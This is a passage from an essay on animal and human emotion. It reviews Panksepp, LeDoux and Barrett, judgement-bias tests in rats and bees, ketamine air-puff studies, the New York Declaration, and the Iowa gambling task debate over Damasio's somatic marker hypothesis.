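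*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes an early experiment in which Panksepp used one kind of stimulation to make a rat attack another rat in apparent anger, and a second kind to make it quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the first kind of stimulation and to turn on the second. Panksepp concluded that the two kinds felt different to the rats.

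The experiment shows that rats avoided one state and sought the other, but it is less clear that they felt anything. LeDoux points to experiments in which researchers flash a picture very briefly, then mask it with another. People say they saw nothing, yet they may sweat or their hearts may speed up. If a human brain can detect a threat and prepare the body without the person noticing, a rat's brain might do so too.

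Panksepp's best reply was that people report emotional feelings when doctors stimulate comparable parts of their brains. He also noted that rats still play after losing most of their cortex early in life. These findings make his view more plausible, but they don't settle whether feelings require a cortex, because the people who reported feelings had an intact one and the rats couldn't report anything.

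### How a judgement-bias test works

People in a low mood tend to expect the worst. An anxious employee may take a message from her boss saying "Can we talk?" as bad news, while a more cheerful colleague would not. Researchers use judgement-bias tests to look for the same tendency in animals. The University of Bristol's *Rats may be pessimistic too* describes the 2004 experiment in which Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl introduced these tests.

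In one experiment, researchers trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet after one tone, and to leave it alone after a tone of a different pitch to avoid 30 seconds of loud noise. They then moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where on any day the cage might be tilted, the bedding damp or an unfamiliar rat inside, and kept the others in stable conditions. After nine days the researchers began to include tones of intermediate pitch, which brought neither food nor noise. The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever for the food tone and for the intermediate tones closest to it.

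Bayes' rule shows why ambiguous tones are useful. Suppose a rat values the pellet at 1 and the noise at −1, so it should press whenever food is more likely than noise. Before hearing the tone, a contented rat thinks food is 60% likely (odds of 3 to 2), while a gloomy rat thinks it is 40% likely (odds of 2 to 3). Each rat then multiplies its odds by how many times more likely the tone is with food than with noise.

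| Tone | Fit with food compared with noise | Contented rat's probability of food | Gloomy rat's probability of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food tone | 20 times better | 97% | 93% |
| Halfway tone | Equal | 60% | 40% |
| Noise tone | 20 times worse | 7% | 3% |

Both rats should press for the food tone and hold back for the noise tone. Only the halfway tone separates them.

A rat could also decline to press the lever because it cared less about food. If it thought food and noise equally likely but valued the pellet at only 0.8, pressing would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.1. Harding and her colleagues found no difference between the groups in how fast they ate freely available pellets, which counts against this explanation. But judging by their statistics, they tested only nine rats, so they could easily have missed a difference. The rats in unpredictable housing were also slower to respond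 to the food tone itself, which a loss of interest in food would explain at least as well as pessimism would.

### What many such tests have found

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar et al., 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. On average, animals in better conditions responded more optimistically than animals in worse ones, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal in better conditions would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen animal in worse ones about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if conditions made no difference.

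The results varied a lot between studies. Tests in which the animal chose between two responses gave an average difference of 0.43, compared with 0.15 for tests in which it either responded or did nothing. The first kind better separates pessimism from a general reluctance to act, so it is encouraging that its effect was no smaller. Lagisz and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. However, only about a quarter of the results came from trials reported to have been run by people who didn't know which treatment each animal had received.

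Nobody can check an animal's mood independently, so these studies rely on assumptions, such as that a richer cage improves it. The results roughly match what that assumption predicts, which supports it. But the effect is so small that a single animal's score is very weak evidence of its mood.

### Optimistic and pessimistic bumblebees

In 2016 researchers at Queen Mary University of London taught 24 bumblebees that a cylinder under one colour held sugar solution and a cylinder under another held only water. They then tested the bees with a cylinder under an intermediate colour, halfway between the two trained positions. Half the bees got an unexpected drop of stronger sugar solution just before the test, and these bees were quicker to enter the cylinder. They didn't fly faster in general, and they were no quicker to explore completely new colours.

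In a second experiment, a sponge pressed down on each bee for three seconds to simulate a predator's attack. Bees that had just drunk the extra sugar went back to foraging sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward in both insects and mammals, removed the sugar's effect in both experiments.

*Do Insects Have Emotions?*, a critique published the following year, suggests that the sugar may just have increased the bees' appetite. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that this replaces one emotion-related explanation with another, because motivation is itself a mental state. That reply is too hasty, because someone can want a second biscuit more after eating the first without being in a better mood.

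Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, offer an explanation based on how bees learn. When an animal learns that one colour brings food and another doesn't, it often comes to like colours on the far side of the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one. This is called peak shift. For example, if turquoise brings food and green doesn't, a bee may try a bluer shade as readily as turquoise. They found that bees given extra sugar made more visits to an ambiguous colour between the two but tended to make fewer to the colour on the far side, so the sugar seemed to have weakened the peak shift. When they changed the training to remove peak shift, the difference between the groups disappeared.

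This counts against the idea that the bees were optimistic, because an optimistic bee should presumably have been at least as willing to try the colour on the far side. But it doesn't explain why sugar would weaken peak shift, and a change in mood could be the cause.

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) addressed the objection about appetite in a later study, *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*. They trained 48 bees to enter one chamber for a strong sugar solution when they saw one colour, and another chamber for a weaker solution when they saw a second colour. They then stressed some of the bees by shaking or briefly trapping them. When shown an intermediate colour, the stressed bees were less likely than the others to choose the chamber that had held the better reward. A bee that had only lost its appetite should have made no choice. In the researchers' model, the best explanation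 was that stressed bees thought a high reward was less likely.

These results suggest that an insect can enter a lasting state after a good or bad event, and that this state changes its later judgements. If such a state counts as emotion, emotion is very widely shared. However, according to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a 2026 review, researchers have given judgement-bias tests to only three kinds of invertebrate: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

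### Air puffs in mice and people

Mice can't say how they feel but people can, so comparing their responses to the same experience is useful. Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, did this with puffs of air to the eye, like those used to test for glaucoma. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed. The people described the puffs as unpleasant. Repeated puffs made the mice squint more and more, and the mice then made less effort to get a reward.

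The researchers then gave both species ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. At the doses used, people and mice still blinked, but they squinted much less. People still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant. One told the researchers that the puff "was this thing happening to me, but I wasn't really there paying attention" (*Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people*, The Transmitter).

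Researchers recorded brain activity in mice and in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In both species, each puff caused a fast burst of activity across much of the brain, followed by longer-lasting activity. Ketamine left most of the fast burst intact but shortened the later activity.

A simple version of their mathematical model shows how this could stop an emotion from building up. Suppose each puff adds 1 unit of activity, which then fades:

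Activity remaining after *t* seconds = starting activity × exp(−*t* ÷ *τ*)

Here *τ* sets how long the activity lasts. If *τ* is 10 seconds and the puffs are 5 seconds apart, 61% of the activity remains when the next puff arrives, and after eight puffs the total is about 2.5 times the activity from one puff. If ketamine cuts *τ* to 1 second, less than 1% remains, and the total never gets much above the activity from one puff. The brain reacts just as strongly to each puff, but the activity barely accumulates. In the mice, changing only *τ* was enough to fit the effect of ketamine well.

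The human recordings are less independent than they look, because the researchers used only seven of the 14 eligible patients, those whose squinting clearly fell with ketamine and recovered afterwards. This selection was a reasonable way to study what happens in the brain when the drug works, but it makes the effect look more consistent than it was.

Ketamine also shortened the mice's lasting response to a neutral tone, so the drug may reduce the brain's ability to sustain activity of any kind, not just emotion. In *How does the brain turn an experience into an emotion?* (Hamilton, 2025), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett points out that sustained activity also occurs when people remember something or pay attention. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist who was also unconvinced, told The Transmitter that he would like to see whether unpleasant smells, sounds or pictures produce the same pattern.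 Karl Deisseroth, who led the study, replied that the people themselves had described an emotional response. That is good evidence of emotion in the people, but the case for emotion in mice still depends on how much we can infer from similar behaviour and brain activity.

### Panksepp, LeDoux and Barrett

Panksepp, LeDoux and Barrett would all accept that mice and people share many of the brain mechanisms that respond to threats, but they disagree about what those mechanisms produce.

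Panksepp thought that shared brain circuits produce shared feelings. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, he held that emotional states arise below the cortex in all mammals and do not derive from cognition. The air-puff results fit this view. If he was right, the mouse probably feels something unpleasant when it squints, even if it has no thoughts about the feeling. A person's experience may be more elaborate, because people can also worry about the next puff or resent the experimenter.

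LeDoux thinks mammals share circuits that detect danger and defend against it, but that these circuits don't produce fear. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he calls fear "a product of cortical cognitive circuits". In his view, the amygdala, often called the brain's fear centre, makes a person freeze or sweat at the sight of a snake, but the conscious fear comes from other circuits, including some in the prefrontal cortex, that interpret what is happening. He told The Transmitter that researchers could never establish that a mouse's emotional state is comparable to a human's.

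LeDoux draws on the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between two kinds of awareness. Noetic awareness is knowing a fact, such as that a snake is dangerous. Autonoetic awareness is being aware of oneself as the person having the experience, with a past and a possible future. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises a 2021 version of LeDoux's theory in which all emotions are autonoetic. On this view, a hiker is afraid of the snake only if she grasps that it could hurt *her*. Tulving thought only humans had autonoetic awareness. If he and LeDoux are both right, no other animal has emotions in LeDoux's sense.

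LeDoux leaves open the possibility that animals have feelings. He allows that apes and monkeys may have noetic awareness, because they share some of the relevant prefrontal areas with humans, and that other mammals may have something simpler. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary, objects that he still requires too much for emotion, because the basic tone of an emotion is set before human cognitive networks appraise it. His view also has difficulty with babies. A six-month-old probably has no idea of her own past and future, yet it is hard to believe that she isn't frightened when a loud bang makes her scream.

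Barrett goes further than LeDoux by denying that an emotion such as fear has its own circuit or bodily pattern. On her theory, the brain constructs an emotion by using concepts to make sense of sensations from the body and the surroundings. A man whose heart is pounding before a speech may be frightened or excited, depending partly on which concept his brain applies. People learn many of these concepts from their culture. Barrett accepts that an air puff can change a mouse's underlying state, but thinks it probably means something different to a mouse than to a person, because human brains can "create meanings that go beyond sensory and motor differences".

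Barrett's view explains why pounding hearts and wide eyes are poor guides to particular emotions. It less easily explains why the behaviour of Panksepp's rats differed reliably depending on which part of the brain he stimulated. Barrett could answer that he had found circuits for attacking and exploring, and that calling them rage or seeking adds a human interpretation.

*Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, a 2023 review, groups theories like these two together. According to these theories, humans and other animals share the older circuits, but emotional experience, as humans understand it, also requires the cortex.

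LeDoux argues that full human fear requires awareness of oneself in time, which is close to foresight, and Barrett argues that it requires abstract concepts. If either is right, the abilities that supposedly distinguish human reason also help make human emotion what it is. If only humans have those abilities, human emotion is distinctive too, as it is on Boyle's transformative view. If apes have some foresight, LeDoux would have more reason to think that their fear resembles ours. Of the three theories of emotion, only Panksepp's fits easily with the claim that rational planning, rather than emotion, distinguishes human minds from animal minds.

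### Guilt, shame and dread

Even if Panksepp is right about fear and rage, some emotions may be unique to humans. Psychologists often separate primary emotions, such as fear, from secondary ones, such as regret, which usually involve thinking about what happened. The rats that looked back at a meal they had skipped suggest that other animals may feel something like regret. Guilt seems to require more, because an animal would have to think it had done wrong.

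Many dog owners believe that their dogs feel guilty. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. The dog only sometimes had a chance to eat it, and the owner was sometimes misled about what had happened. Owners scolded dogs they believed had disobeyed. The dogs showed the "guilty look", such as lowering the head and avoiding the owner's eyes, more often when they were scolded. Whether they had eaten the treat made no difference to how often they showed it, though the strongest reactions to scolding came from dogs that had not disobeyed.

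A dog's guilty look is a response to an annoyed owner and poor evidence of guilt. The guilty-look experiment doesn't show that dogs never feel guilty, since an innocent child may also look miserable when a parent shouts at her. LeDoux cites Horowitz's work on pets in arguing that processes without consciousness usually explain their behaviour better than conscious ones. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because a dog that cowers from its owner could be feeling afraid.

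Shame is probably even harder for an animal to feel. A man who is ashamed of his accent has to imagine how he seems to other people and at least partly accept the standard they judge him by. A low-ranking chimpanzee that crouches before a dominant one may look ashamed, but it could just be trying to avoid a bite.

Dread of the distant future is the emotion most clearly connected with planning. A woman of forty can lie awake worrying about being poor at seventy. Harding's rats seemed to expect less from the next few seconds, and no animal in the planning studies clearly prepared for anything beyond the next day. We therefore have no good evidence that any other animal dreads something years away. But such dread might not affect the animal's behavior, in which case researchers would probably miss it.

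It is also debatable whether dread of this kind is a separate emotion. Panksepp could say that the woman feels ordinary fear and that only its object is new. In that case, what distinguishes her from other animals is her ability to imagine being seventy, and the claim still holds. LeDoux would say that her awareness of herself at seventy is part of the emotion. Guilt raises the same question. It might be ordinary distress combined with the thought "I did wrong", or a new emotion that this thought makes possible. Separating the distress from the thought seems artificial, because someone who stopped thinking she had done wrong would normally stop feeling guilty.

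### The New York Declaration

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at a conference at New York University. The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo organised the declaration, and several hundred researchers have signed it.

The declaration says there is "strong scientific support" for thinking that other mammals and birds have conscious experiences. It says there is at least a "realistic possibility" that all vertebrates do, including reptiles, amphibians and fish, as well as many invertebrates, such as octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that ignoring such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

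The declaration doesn't say that anyone has proved that animals are conscious, or that bees probably are, since a realistic possibility could be well below 50%. It also doesn't say which emotions any animal has. An animal could consciously feel warmth or pain without feeling fear, and Barrett could accept everything the declaration says about mammals while denying that they have human emotion categories.

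LeDoux would probably object to "strong scientific support", because he thinks experiments on animals seldom show that consciousness, rather than an unconscious process, caused the behaviour. He also warns against tying the ethical treatment of animals to a scientific question that may never be answered with certainty. The declaration avoids that problem fairly well because it calls for taking a possibility seriously instead of waiting for proof.

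## Patients and experiments that test whether reason works without emotion

We can say that rational planning, rather than emotion, distinguishes human minds only if we can tell the two apart. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than two thousand years. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have also studied how people reason after brain damage has changed their emotions.

Reason and emotion might be separable in one sense but not in another. They are separable in concept if we can say what one is without mentioning the other. They are separable in mechanism if damage can impair one and leave the other intact. They are separable in successful action if someone with only one of them would still do well. A car's engine and steering, for example, are separable in concept and in mechanism but not in successful action, because a driver needs both to get to work.

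The claim that rational planning distinguishes human minds depends mainly on reason and emotion being separable in concept. Planning could be unique to humans even if people planned badly without emotion, just as birds have their own way of flying even though they can't fly without breathing.

### Hume, the Stoics and Nussbaum

Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A man can work out by reasoning that the last train leaves at eleven, but he will hurry only if he wants to get home.

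Hume's passions include calm ones, such as kindness to children and a general desire for one's own good. He thought people mistake these for reason because they hardly notice feeling them. On this view, a woman who saves for retirement instead of buying a motorbike does so because one of her passions is stronger than another, not because reason has overcome passion.

If Hume is right, reason and emotion are separable in concept, but nobody could act on reason alone. Korsgaard would deny that reason only serves our desires, because she thinks people can ask whether a desire is worth acting on. Hume also counted all desires as passions, including those that are not emotions on their own, such as wanting to catch a train, so his argument shows at most that a planner has to want something.

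The ancient Stoics denied that reason and emotion can be separated even in concept. They thought that being afraid means judging that something bad is coming and that one ought to shrink from it. They considered most such judgements false, because they believed that only a bad character can really harm a person. They accepted that an animal that can't make judgements therefore has no emotions. Seneca wrote that wild animals have impulses that resemble anger but are not anger.

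The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum revived the Stoic theory in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) but dropped its claim that emotions are usually mistaken. For her, an emotion is a judgement that something important to one's own life is at stake. A woman who grieves for her mother judges that someone who mattered enormously to her is gone. Nussbaum wanted the theory to allow for grief and fear in animals, so she included judgements that need no language. A dog, for example, can see a raised stick as a threat.

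Phobias are a problem for both versions too, because a man who fears spiders he believes are harmless would have to judge both that they are dangerous and that they aren't. People do contradict themselves, but he would probably say that he has only one opinion about spiders and is afraid despite it.

If the Stoics are right, only creatures that can make judgements have emotions, so emotion would help distinguish humans from animals. If Nussbaum is right, animals share both emotion and a simple kind of judgement with us. Either way, it is hard to classify emotion as animal and judgement as distinctively human. Boyle's transformative view and the theories of LeDoux and Barrett raise a similar difficulty.

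### The layered brain

In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain has three layers that evolved one after another. The oldest, which he called the reptilian complex, handled instinct. The next, the limbic system, handled emotion. The newest, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, handled abstract planning, tool-making, language and self-awareness. MacLean thought each layer had its own intelligence and memory. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* describes the popular version as "a primitive crocodile, a panicky mouse, and a pragmatic human being".

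The parts of the brain did not evolve in the order MacLean proposed, so his model does not give the claim an anatomical basis, with shared emotion in old tissue and human reason in new tissue. The basal ganglia, which belong to his reptilian complex, are found in the earliest jawed fish, according to Scientific American. Font, in *Reptiles*, adds that reptiles' brains have the same major subdivisions as those of all other vertebrates. Evolution seems mostly to have enlarged and reorganised existing parts instead of adding a new layer.

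Rats also have a neocortex, the newest layer in MacLean's model and the one he associated with reason, so having one can't be what sets humans apart.

These facts don't refute Panksepp's evidence that stimulating regions below the cortex produces emotional behaviour. A region can be important for emotion without belonging to a separate emotional brain. But we can't infer from the brain's evolution that reason and emotion have separable mechanisms. To find out, researchers have to test what people can still do after part of the brain is damaged.

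### A patient who passed the tests and ruined his life

In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, whose history Schneider and Koenigs (2017) summarise in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. He had been a responsible man until he had surgery at 35 to remove a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

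Afterwards EVR lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He started a business that others could see was a bad idea, then went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he soon began a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence and attention.

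*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that a patient with prefrontal damage had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. When the researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were comparable to other people's, but he didn't act sensibly when the problems were his own.

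EVR and similar patients did seem to lack normal emotion. In a 1990 study, patients with this kind of damage sweated less than other people when they looked at emotionally powerful pictures. Schneider and Koenigs also describe research on Vietnam War veterans with head wounds. Those with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. They reported normal amounts of tiredness and poor sleep but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness.

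### Somatic markers

Damasio concluded that EVR chose badly because his emotions no longer helped him choose. His explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, works roughly like this:

1. Someone does something that turns out well or badly, and has an emotional reaction in the body, such as a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps link that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it.
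3. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain brings back the reaction or simulates it. This is the somatic marker ("soma" is Greek for body).
4. The marker acts as a warning or an encouragement, so the person can drop some options quickly and think about the rest.

Suppose a woman once lent her brother-in-law money and never got it back. When he asks again, she has a sinking feeling before she works out what the loan would cost her. According to Damasio, someone with EVR's damage might remember the first loan clearly and still say yes.

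In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) argues that emotion assists reasoning rather than replacing it, and he rejects explanations of human decisions that rely on conditioning alone or cognition alone. In his theory, a person plans well partly because past rewards and punishments have given the imagined outcomes a value. This matters for the comparison with animals because much of the argument about ravens and apes has treated learned value and planning as rival explanations.

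### The Iowa gambling task

Because EVR passed the usual tests, Bechara and his colleagues at the University of Iowa designed one that was more like real life. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the penalties work or that the game will end after 100 cards.

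The amounts below are for the first ten cards of each deck. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the order of the penalties, so one can work out a player's net gain or loss after eight cards.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net after eight cards | Net after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
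| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, a net loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from deck C bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $25 a card. Someone who took 60 cards in total from A and B and 40 from C and D would lose about $500 on average (60 × −25 + 40 × 25 = −500).

Bechara and colleagues tested EVR, six similar patients and 44 healthy people. The healthy people tried all four decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, even though several had memory problems. EVR did no better when he played again a month later and twice more after that, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

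The researchers called the problem "myopia" for the future. To test whether the patients were instead too fond of rewards or didn't mind punishment, they reversed the game so that the penalties came at once and the rewards came later. The patients now seemed to avoid the immediate penalties and miss out on the later rewards, which neither explanation predicts. But the researchers had not published those results. They had also selected patients partly for having made bad decisions in life, so the study can't show how often this kind of damage has such effects.

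In 1997 the same group interrupted the game every so often to ask players what they knew about it, and measured how much they sweated before each choice. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* reports that healthy players began to sweat before risky choices, and to choose well, before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never began to sweat before risky choices. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

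### Whether players know more than they seem to

The 1997 experiment became famous for the idea that people's bodies respond to a situation before they consciously understand it, but the evidence for this was weak. The researchers had only asked players open questions about what they knew and how they felt about the game, and people often leave out things they aren't sure of when they answer such questions.

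Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students a more detailed questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck and to say how much it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. The researchers could then calculate what a student should expect from each deck:

Expected gain per card = payment − (penalties per ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

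A student who said that deck A paid $100 a card and had five penalties in ten cards, averaging $250 each, would have given enough information to calculate an expected loss of $25 a card, whether or not she had calculated it herself.

When the researchers first asked, after 20 cards, most students already knew which decks had been best for them. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Almost everyone who chose well could give numbers that justified the choice. One exception seemed to be choosing at random, and another described the decks well in words.

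This removes the main evidence that unconscious feelings guide healthy players before they know anything. But as Maia and McClelland admit, it doesn't show that conscious knowledge guided the players' choices. A student might have worked out her answers only when someone asked for them.

They also question what the sweating means. Decks A and B are both worse and more variable than C and D. In another study, researchers made the good decks the more variable ones. Players still preferred the good decks but sweated more before choosing them. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than warn the player that a deck is bad.

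### Whether the patients just fail to change course

Maia and McClelland instead explain the patients' behaviour as a difficulty with reversal learning, which means giving up a choice that has been working. A player who takes eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead and has never seen a penalty, but has to abandon the deck to do well. Similarly, a man whose office has moved may drive off towards the old building even though he knows the new address.

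Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this by reordering the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start, while keeping the average gains and losses the same. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This is probably the best evidence against the original interpretation, because people who can't foresee consequences should have trouble with either order.

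Maia and McClelland also doubt that the game tests foresight. Each card's gain and penalty arrive together, so a player who cared only about the next card would still do best to avoid decks A and B.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that their hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. Its central point is that people need an emotional signal as well as knowledge to choose well, whether or not they are conscious of the signal. The best evidence for this claim is the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, and the students' detailed answers don't affect the claim.

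They also argue that reversal learning itself needs an emotional signal, because something has to make the player stop. They point out that many such patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule also changes.

Maia and McClelland (2005) reply that switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape depends on one part of the brain, and giving up a choice that is no longer rewarded (reversal learning) depends on another. They also argue that a "stop" signal need not involve the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, which helps select actions, and damage to the relevant part of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. Sending the signal through the body and back would be slower and less reliable.

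Maia and McClelland seem to have the better case about the gambling task. They accept that they haven't disproved the somatic marker hypothesis, only shown that the results don't require it. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, say that the evidence for it comes largely from this one task. Bechara and colleagues disagree and put more weight on the patients' lack of emotional reactions. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still treats the emotional and cognitive explanations as rivals.

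But even if the signal never leaves the brain, it marks a deck that has become bad, and without it the patients don't act on what they know. Whether it counts as emotion depends on the definition, because it evaluates something and changes behaviour but may involve no bodily response or feeling. The patients' results therefore suggest that good choices depend on something emotional only if emotion is defined broadly enough not to require a bodily response.

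### What else the damage impairs

The damage affects both emotion and reasoning, which makes it harder to say what these patients show. Some of the early tests supplied the goal and the possible answers, which made the patients' reasoning look better than it is. Schneider and Koenigs report that when patients have to find an apartment or plan how to save money, they come up with fewer workable options than other people. The patients may also choose inconsistently, preferring X to Y and Y to Z but not always X to Z.

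The 2025 four-in-a-row study, mentioned earlier for its two-step task, found a problem with planning itself in patients with ventromedial damage. They played worse than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. They also seemed to look fewer moves ahead and overlook more of the patterns on the board, according to a model the researchers fitted to their moves. A board game gives people little reason to feel guilt or dread, so a lack of emotion doesn't obviously explain this. A defender of somatic markers could say that players need some sense of which positions are promising, and that this is a mild form of emotion. That is possible, but it requires a very broad definition of emotion.

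The patients still have some emotions, and many are unusually irritable and easily frustrated. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, although accepting would bring them more money. Too much anger could explain this, but the difference shrinks when the money is visible and immediate, so the patients may instead have trouble valuing money they can't see.

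In 2010 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues suggested that the patients lack insight into their own emotions. A healthy person who gets an insulting offer can notice the urge to refuse it, consider what refusing would cost, and accept. This is very close to what Korsgaard means by stepping back from an impulse. The same lack of insight could explain why patients feel less guilt and embarrassment, since people who don't think about how their actions affect others have less to feel guilty about. If Koenigs and his colleagues are right, these patients still have emotions but can't reflect on them properly. That would support the idea that reflection matters to human life, but not the idea that it works apart from emotion.

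The age at which the damage occurs also matters. Adults who acquire it usually still know how people ought to behave. Those who suffered it as small children are often worse off, with impulsive behaviour and bad relationships that last into adulthood, despite fairly normal intelligence. In one study they approved of seriously selfish acts of violence more often than patients injured as adults did. People may need normal emotions to learn moral standards, even if they can later state those standards without feeling much. But the damage could also have disrupted other kinds of learning, and such cases are rare.

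### When weaker emotions help

Emotion can also get in the way of good decisions. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave people $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. If they invested, they lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Investing therefore returned $1.25 on average, while not investing kept $1. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

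The researchers compared 19 healthy people with 15 patients who had damage to brain areas important for emotion and 7 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain.

| | Patients with impaired emotion | Healthy people | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
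| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

Healthy people became cautious after losing a coin toss, although each toss was independent of the last. The patients with impaired emotion did not become cautious after losses, and they made more money.

Some of that money was due to luck. Given how often they invested, the three groups would have ended with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00 with average luck. How often they invested is therefore better evidence than how much they earned.

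It is also doubtful that these patients were reasoning better. They invested about as often regardless of what had happened in the previous round, so they may simply have been willing to take any risk. The researchers could have tested this by varying the payment. If tails had paid only $1.50, for example, investing would have lost money on average. All the patients with impaired emotion had also done badly at the Iowa gambling task, so the same indifference to losses probably explains both results.

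A patient Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error* (1994) shows both effects outside the laboratory. He drove to an appointment on icy roads and came to a patch where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. He remembered that he shouldn't brake, and drove calmly across. The next day Damasio offered him two possible dates for his next visit, and he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. On the ice he only had to follow a rule he already knew, but he had no rule for when to stop thinking about the appointment. Most people would have got bored or embarrassed and picked a date.

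A person with impaired emotion can evidently do well when the odds are known and one policy is always best, but most important decisions aren't like that. Shiv and colleagues suggest that researchers ask when emotion helps, instead of whether it helps in general.

### Imagining the future and waiting for rewards

Many plans require people to give up something now for something better later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula is:

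Present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay)

People with a larger *k* are less patient. Suppose someone can have $20 now or $35 in 30 days. If their *k* is 0.03, the later reward is worth $35 ÷ 1.9, or about $18.40, so they take the $20. If it is 0.02, the later reward is worth $35 ÷ 1.6, or about $21.90, so they wait.

Imagining the future seems to make people more patient. Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, scanned people's brains while they chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On some trials, the researchers reminded them of upcoming events in their own lives, such as a planned holiday. People discounted later rewards less on these trials, and the effect was larger in those who pictured the events more.

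One explanation is that imagining the holiday makes people feel some of its pleasure now, which makes the later reward more attractive relative to the money on offer. If so, foresight works partly through emotion. But a reminder might also just draw attention to the date or make the money seem more useful, and the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

The case of K.C., a Canadian man with amnesia, shows that people can be patient without picturing the future. *Episodic future thinking and episodic counterfactual thinking* describes how people build imagined events from elements of remembered ones, so people who lose their memories of past events often can't imagine future ones either. K.C. could do neither after a motorcycle accident damaged his brain. In 2012 Donna Kwan and her colleagues reported that he still discounted later rewards at a normal rate and made consistent choices,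 though he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he would rather wait for it.

This was only one patient, and he may have relied on general knowledge, such as that $35 is more than $20 and that a month isn't very long. Later studies had conflicting results on whether reminders of the future make people with amnesia more willing to wait. In 2015 Kwan's group found that they could, while a group led by Daniela Palombo found that they didn't. Still, K.C.'s choices show that a person can choose to wait for a reward without imagining the future. A chimpanzee that waits two minutes for more food is therefore not necessarily imagining the future either.

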